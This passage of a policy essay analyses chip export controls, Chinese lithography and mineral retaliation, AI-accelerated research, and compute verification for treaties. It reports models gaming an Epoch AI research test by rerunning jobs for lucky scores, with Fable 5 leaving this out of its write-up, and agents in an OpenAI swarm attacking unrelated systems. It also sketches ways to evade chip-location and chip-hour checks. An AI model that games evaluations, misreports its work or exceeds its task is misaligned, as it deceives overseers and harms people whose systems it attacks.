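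An EUV machine is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. The team included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names and copied parts of ASML's machines (TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*). The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. By August 2026 the prototype had still made no chips.

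In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML's recent machines use about 500 watts. If power alone determined the speed, a machine that prints 200 wafers an hour at 500 watts would print six an hour at 15 watts.

An EUV lithography machine is harder to copy than a nutmeg tree. Poivre's sailors didn't have to understand how a nutmeg seedling grew, because it contained everything it needed to become a tree. A stolen drawing of an EUV machine's mirror doesn't tell a factory how to polish one, and the people who polish the mirrors don't know how to build the laser. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts 5,100 ASML suppliers and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine.

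The parts also have to be extremely reliable, because a copy that can print a test pattern can still be useless in a factory if it stops too often. Suppose a machine stops whenever any one of its 100 modules fails. If each module works 99.9% of the time, the machine runs about 90% of the time. If each works 99% of the time, it runs only 37% of the time.

#### What hiring, spying and money have bought

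Hiring gives China some of the knowledge that drawings leave out. CSIS reports that SiCarrier, an equipment company linked to Huawei, recruits aggressively from foreign competitors. Spying has also helped. In 2025 a South Korean court jailed a former Samsung manager for leaking memory technology to CXMT. But one engineer usually knows only one part of the process, and a newcomer needs hundreds of engineers, as well as suppliers who can do the work.

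China's main national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. Chinese support also includes local subsidies and cheap loans. The money helped build SMIC and CXMT into large manufacturers. It also attracted companies that never made anything useful, and in 2022 investigators detained several of the fund's managers on suspicion of corruption.

Leaders of China's chip industry are not satisfied either. In an article that TrendForce described in March 2026, they called the industry "small, fragmented and weak", with about 3,600 chip designers and more than 180 equipment companies. They wanted the country to pool money and people to build a Chinese ASML. Subsidies that every province can hand out tend to produce many small companies, but building a lithography machine takes a few very good ones working together for decades.

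### Did the controls speed China up?

The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that the controls gave the United States time but also pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. In February 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* likewise listed assumptions in American policy that might prove wrong, including that controls would throttle Chinese chip production.

Beijing decided to make more of its own chips well before the controls. It set up the chip fund in 2014, and a year later an industrial plan, Made in China 2025, led to a target of making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025. China missed that target by a wide margin, partly because its companies could buy better chips abroad. Huawei, for example, had TSMC make its processors until 2020.

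The controls changed how those companies behaved. Once Huawei couldn't use TSMC, it had to order from SMIC and share what it had learned from its mistakes. Chinese toolmakers also gained customers who would never have risked an untested machine while they could still buy a foreign one. But the controls also kept EUV machines out of China. If ASML had delivered the one it sold in 2018, SMIC would probably be using Dutch equipment to make better chips today.

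The controls therefore probably made China more self-reliant and, for the time being, less capable. In the pepper example, a high toll made it worthwhile to start rival plantations. American policy gave China a similar incentive to make its own chips, but also withheld technology it needed to do so. It is impossible to measure how much the controls sped up China's move towards self-reliance, and Beijing added to the pressure by keeping out most of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's market for AI servers.

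### Rhodium's two futures

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how American policy and Chinese production would together affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies.

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
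| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under the looser policy, Washington lets Chinese customers rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it stops remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks any coherent policy has to close the illegal and unregulated channels, but that a muddled policy somewhere between the two is most likely.

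The ratio of 17 makes strict enforcement look most valuable when Chinese production is weak, but that is partly an effect of using ratios. If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in all four cases, then under looser controls China has 20 units with weak production and 33 with fast growth. Under strict controls it has 6 and 20. Strict enforcement therefore reduces China's compute by 14 units when production is weak and 13 when it grows fast. Fast growth in production adds about the same amount.

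The table assumes that policy does not affect Chinese production, which is the point the two sides dispute. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese production. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy, and strict enforcement would only have widened the lead in the years before then. Someone who expects those years to be decisive would still choose strict enforcement. But if production depends mainly on how soon Chinese engineers can make memory and lithography machines work, and Beijing is already funding that work as fast as it can, strict enforcement keeps its full value.

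### A gap of months

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead in models at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August Rhodium study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), rated China's models as equal to those of the G7 countries and their partners, but found that the G7 group dominates semiconductors.

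A large lead in compute can amount to a short lead in time, because AI is improving so fast. Suppose the leader uses four times as much compute for training each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given result to a third. The leader's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. If a follower knows the same methods but has R times less compute, it is where the leader was t years ago, where

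12ᵗ = R, so t = log R / log 12.

A 7-fold gap then means a lag of a little over nine months, a 12-fold gap one year, and a 17-fold gap about 14 months. If progress slowed to fourfold a year, the 7-fold gap would mean a lag of 17 months. These growth rates are only illustrative, and the formula assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into training. But it suggests that a lag of less than a year is about what a 7-fold gap should produce.

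The estimate of three to six months is shorter than that, which Parekh attributes to smuggled Nvidia chips, rented ones, and distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. Rhodium's ratio already counts rented chips, but distillation gives Chinese companies some of the benefit of American compute without their using it.

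Smuggling may also have been larger than earlier estimates suggested. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, citing its own data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power, that would be over a million H100s, more than Huawei's total output for 2026.

The US government and American AI companies moved against all three sources in November 2026, so the next year or so should show how much those sources mattered. According to Tao, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that the gap could widen through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that the gap could last "for quite some time", but thought China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

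#### What denial has cost China

A country whose best model is a few months behind the leading one can still lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that H200 sales up to the American limit would raise China's total processing power in 2026 to more than three and a half times what it would otherwise have been.

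Denying chips to China has therefore probably reduced how much AI it can use more than it has reduced the quality of its best models. But Beijing's own limits on H200 imports also contributed to the shortage in 2026.

### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China's own chokepoint is in minerals. The rare earths are 17 metals used in, among other things, strong magnets for cars, missiles and disk drives. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near islands that both countries claim. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped for about two months. China, which mined over 90% of the world's supply, denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still dispute how complete the stoppage was. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. Prices rose about tenfold before collapsing, and China dropped the quotas in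 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

From 2023 China used licences instead of quotas, often soon after an American measure.

| American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, from October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, 3 December 2024 |
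| New tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, 4 April 2025 |
| Entity List extended to companies owned by those on it, 29 September 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing them, 9 October 2025 |

Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in night-vision lenses and optical fibre. The magnet licences of April 2025 had the quickest effect. Within about two months, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets.

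The October rules copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, for example, $10 of rare earths in a $10,000 motor. China would have decided case by case whether to license exports of rare earths for making advanced chips.

President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then agreed a truce with President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The United States suspended its ownership rule and lowered some tariffs. China kept the licence requirements of April 2025, so it could still slow deliveries of magnets without announcing anything.

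China threatened countermeasures when the United States restricted remote access in November 2026. On 2 December, Rhodium still expected fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to tighter controls.

### A monopoly built at the refinery

Akimitsu gives gallium production an HHI of about 9,800, which corresponds to one country having 99% of the market. The HHI for rare-earth processing is 8,100, which corresponds to a 90% share.

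This concentration owes less to nature than that of nutmeg, which grew only on Banda. Gallium occurs in tiny amounts in aluminium ores, which are common in many countries, and companies extract it when they refine those ores. Akimitsu compared reserves, mining and refining for several minerals and found that concentration was always lowest in reserves and highest in refining. China has only about half the world's known rare-earth reserves.

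The United States led the world in rare earth production until the 1980s, mostly from one mine at Mountain Pass, California. China then built up its mines and refineries with state support and, for many years, loose pollution rules, and sold at prices others couldn't match. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production of gallium between 2013 and 2016.

Other countries can in principle build refineries, and after 2010 some did. Japan lent money to the Australian company Lynas and reduced the share of its rare earths that came from China from about 90% to about 60%. The American company Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. A refinery with heavy debts may not survive a lower price, as the planters in the pepper example could once they had paid to clear their land. Investors who remember Molycorp will hesitate to fund another refinery.

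Governments can solve that problem by guaranteeing a price. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised Mountain Pass's new owner at least $110 a kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price. Such a guarantee costs a government little because these markets are small. Copying a refinery also looks much easier than copying an EUV machine, though the heavier rare earths are difficult to separate and most of the experts are Chinese.

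### Two chokepoints facing each other

Suppose a new chip control would benefit the United States by 30 units, but China would respond by withholding magnets, which would harm the United States by 50. If Washington believes the threat, it does better not to impose the control. If it then builds enough refineries and stockpiles to reduce the harm to 20, the control becomes worth imposing. China can make the same calculation about withholding its minerals and losing access to American technology. Each side therefore has a reason to keep the truce while it works to end its dependence on the other, and the truce may last only until one of them succeeds.

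Restrictions on minerals do damage faster than restrictions on chipmaking equipment. A car factory can run out of magnets in weeks, while a shortage of lithography machines holds a country back over many years. This makes minerals useful for forcing a quick bargain, as in 2025, when the United States suspended its ownership rule. But China hasn't used them to obtain EUV machines, and the threat of mineral restrictions didn't prevent the remote-access rule, which Washington issued days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

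Spice monopolists rarely faced a trading partner that could retaliate by withholding a different good, as China can with minerals. Egypt and Venice needed each other, but as seller and buyer of the same pepper. The people of Banda had no second product they could threaten to withhold from the Dutch.

India offers a closer parallel. Europeans were strong at sea, but the Mughal emperor controlled the ports and the cloth they wanted to buy. In 1695 English pirates robbed a Mughal ship returning from Mecca. Officials in the port of Surat locked up the English East India Company's staff and stopped its trade, although the company had not sent the pirates. To resume trading, the company agreed to help escort the pilgrim ships.

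## Whether a lead in computing power can entrench itself

A spice monopoly earned money that could buy warships to protect it, but the spices themselves could not improve the warships. Compute may be different, because AI developers use it to develop better AI. If a lead in compute helps its holder widen that lead, rivals may never have the time that Poivre had to raise clove trees on Mauritius, and the Spice Route pattern would not apply to chips.

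The argument has four steps, and each needs evidence:

1. **Compute speeds up AI research.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and also to run AI agents that write code and watch experiments for them.
2. **Better AI speeds up the next round of research.** People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, models build their successors without human help.
3. **Better AI strengthens control of the hardware.** It might design better chips, or help officials find the smugglers behind shell companies.
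4. **The gain arrives before rivals catch up.** A leader whose discoveries everyone can copy within a month gains little from making them first.

### How much faster is AI research?

The first two steps have the most evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

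These agents use a lot of compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day, which would rent about 320 accelerators around the clock at $3 an hour each.

A 46% success rate saves less time than it seems to, because the researcher has to check the agent's work and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. With the agent, the task takes the researcher an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At March's success rate, it would have taken 2.8 hours, only slightly less than without the agent. If checking takes more than about 83 minutes, the researcher is better off without the agent even at 46%.

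An October 2026 test by Epoch AI suggests that checking AI models' research can be slow. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models were each given 3,000 hours of accelerator time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

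Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the human method, did not fully match it. However, the test covers only one technique, and agents at a leading company can use far more than 3,000 accelerator-hours, which 125 accelerators provide in a day.

In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, still found it hard to tell how much AI was accelerating the search for better algorithms. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more definite. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That share of a doubling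 means AI sped up improvement by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8).

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

### When a gain feeds on itself

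Research can go faster without running away. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another r times as large as that. The total is

10% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10% / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. At r = 0.2, the original 10% grows to 12.5%, and at r = 0.8 it grows to 50%. At r = 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, and progress continues until something else stops it.

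In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts r between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simplified version. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later article by Naam (2026), compares forecasts with data from inside AI companies. An extrapolation from benchmarks implies that in September the best models could complete 80% of tasks about 27 hours long. That is 133 times Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal work, which is about 12 minutes.

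The AI Futures Project reads the evidence very differently. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written after METR's report, forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. The measurements are evidence that AI has caused a real acceleration, but they don't establish whether r is above or below 1.

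Experiments are a likely bottleneck. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent thinking and programming and six spent waiting for results. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research could go at most 1.7 times as fast. This limit makes runaway progress less likely, but it also makes a lead in compute more valuable. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, so it spends less time waiting than a rival with equally good agents but few chips.

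The third step is slower still. In 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1% and had improved a circuit for its next TPU. Such gains are useful but small, and a better design doesn't shorten the months it takes to process a wafer or the years it takes to build a new factory. Data centres also have to wait for power. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI helps officials catch smugglers more than it helps smugglers evade them.

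### Copies and ageing chips

Rivals can also learn from the leader's models. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to pass for an ordinary customer's.

A follower that copies the leader can stay only a short time behind while the gap in ability grows. If copying always takes six months and the leader doubles its pace, the follower will still be six months behind, but those six months will contain what used to be a year's progress.

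Chips lose their relative value quickly. Suppose the country in the earlier cloud example, which owns 100,000 accelerators and loses a fifth of them each year, can't buy any more. The world's largest training run now needs 25,000 of the same chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a finding that training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. Suppose this growth continues, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given result by two-thirds each year.

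| Years without new chips | Working chips | Chips needed for the largest run | Stock as a multiple of the largest run | What the stock can do, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 60,000 | 400,000 | 0.15 | 5.4 times |
| 3 | 40,000 | 1.6 million | 0.025 | 10.8 times |

Within a year the country can no longer match the largest training run, mainly because that run has grown. Even if none of its chips failed, its stock of chips would only just be large enough after a year. But if the country learns the better methods, its models keep improving, and after three years it can produce results that would take more than ten times its whole stock today. Cutting off supply is therefore a good way to stay ahead of a rival, but it is unlikely to prevent the rival from eventually reaching a particular dangerous ability.

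The chips of the leader in computing power age like everyone else's, so it has to keep buying new ones from the same few suppliers to hold its lead, whereas a clove tree can bear for decades. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped deliveries, the lead would shrink as soon as anyone else could make chips in quantity.

### Amodei and Huang

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the feedback has already begun. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wants companies to slow down without stopping, and believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating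 its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

An obvious objection to Amodei's proposed AI slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called that argument "absolutely correct", so he wants to slow China as well. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and says he also wanted action against smuggling and remote access. The remote-access rule followed two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and still favours working with China on safety.

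If a rival keeps up its old pace, the leader can delay its own progress by the length of its lead before the rival catches up. By the earlier formula, Rhodium's projections for 2027 imply that strict enforcement would lengthen the American lead by less than three months, from a little over nine months to a year. A two-year slowdown would require a 144-fold lead in computing power, or China's agreement to slow down too.

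Anthropic is more optimistic. In a scenario described by The Decoder, the United States gets a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracking down on distillation. The formula leaves out distillation, so stopping it could lengthen the lead, though probably not by a whole year.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, plays down recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development, according to Rhodium Group. If he is right, a lead of a few months is not decisive, and who supplies the world's chips in ten years matters more. In that case, tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

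Chips age, which gives Huang's argument some support. If Chinese developers relied on American chips, Washington could stop deliveries later and expect the developers to fall behind within about a year. But a year would be too long if the decisive advances took only months. Beijing has also refused so far to become that dependent.

Both men's companies have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales under tighter controls, while Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. But the two men also have a substantive disagreement about timing. If AI can replace researchers in 2027, Chinese factories that catch up in the 2030s will matter much less, and the case for strict controls is strong. If Naam is right about the loop, the controls' long-term effect on Chinese industry deserves more weight.

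### Counting chips for a treaty

A slowdown that included China would need inspectors, and the narrow supply chain would make their work easier. According to Ansari's summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs use a lot of power at physical sites, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count calculations.

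*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers may be able to split a training run among many sites, which would make each site harder to notice. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

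Future chips could also reveal their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send its replies from somewhere else.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were used for, and one way to check is to account for the hours each chip runs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm the purpose of 90% of them, 720,000 remain unexplained. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so a cheat with similar chips and methods could complete such a run in under four months using only the unexplained hours. More efficient methods would shorten that time.

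Chips that reliably meter their own calculations would help, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, which is too late to verify a slowdown in 2027. Ansari also warns that chip production might not stay concentrated for much longer than the roughly five and a half to eight years this would take.

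If China fills its data centres with Huawei's chips, TSMC's records will no longer be enough, and inspectors will also need access to SMIC. Inspectors could still manage two sets of records, but the method would fail if many countries could make good AI chips in secret. Export controls therefore have mixed effects on a future treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating compute reduces the number of governments that must take part. But controls also encourage the excluded countries to build their own factories, which makes verification harder later.

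### Power that nobody can check

The concentration that helps inspectors could also let one government or company dominate everyone else. If AI does speed up AI research, developers may use their most powerful models internally and never release them. Outsiders might learn little about these models. In METR's study, for example, Anthropic gave the team unusual access but also decided which evidence the public could see.

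Amodei proposes that every leading AI company admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit on the pace of development that applied equally to every company would tend to keep the leader ahead.

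Technical controls can concentrate power further. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits in each chip track a licensed usage allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Whoever issued the licences could shut down data centres anywhere, including those of countries that had bought chips so that no foreign company could switch them off.

The chips could instead require approval from several governments, so that no single government could grant itself unlimited use. But any of them could then stop everyone else's work by refusing approval, just as the holder of one of ten castles on a river could block traffic. Inspectors who only count chips don't need the power to stop anyone's work, and rival governments can keep copies of the same records.
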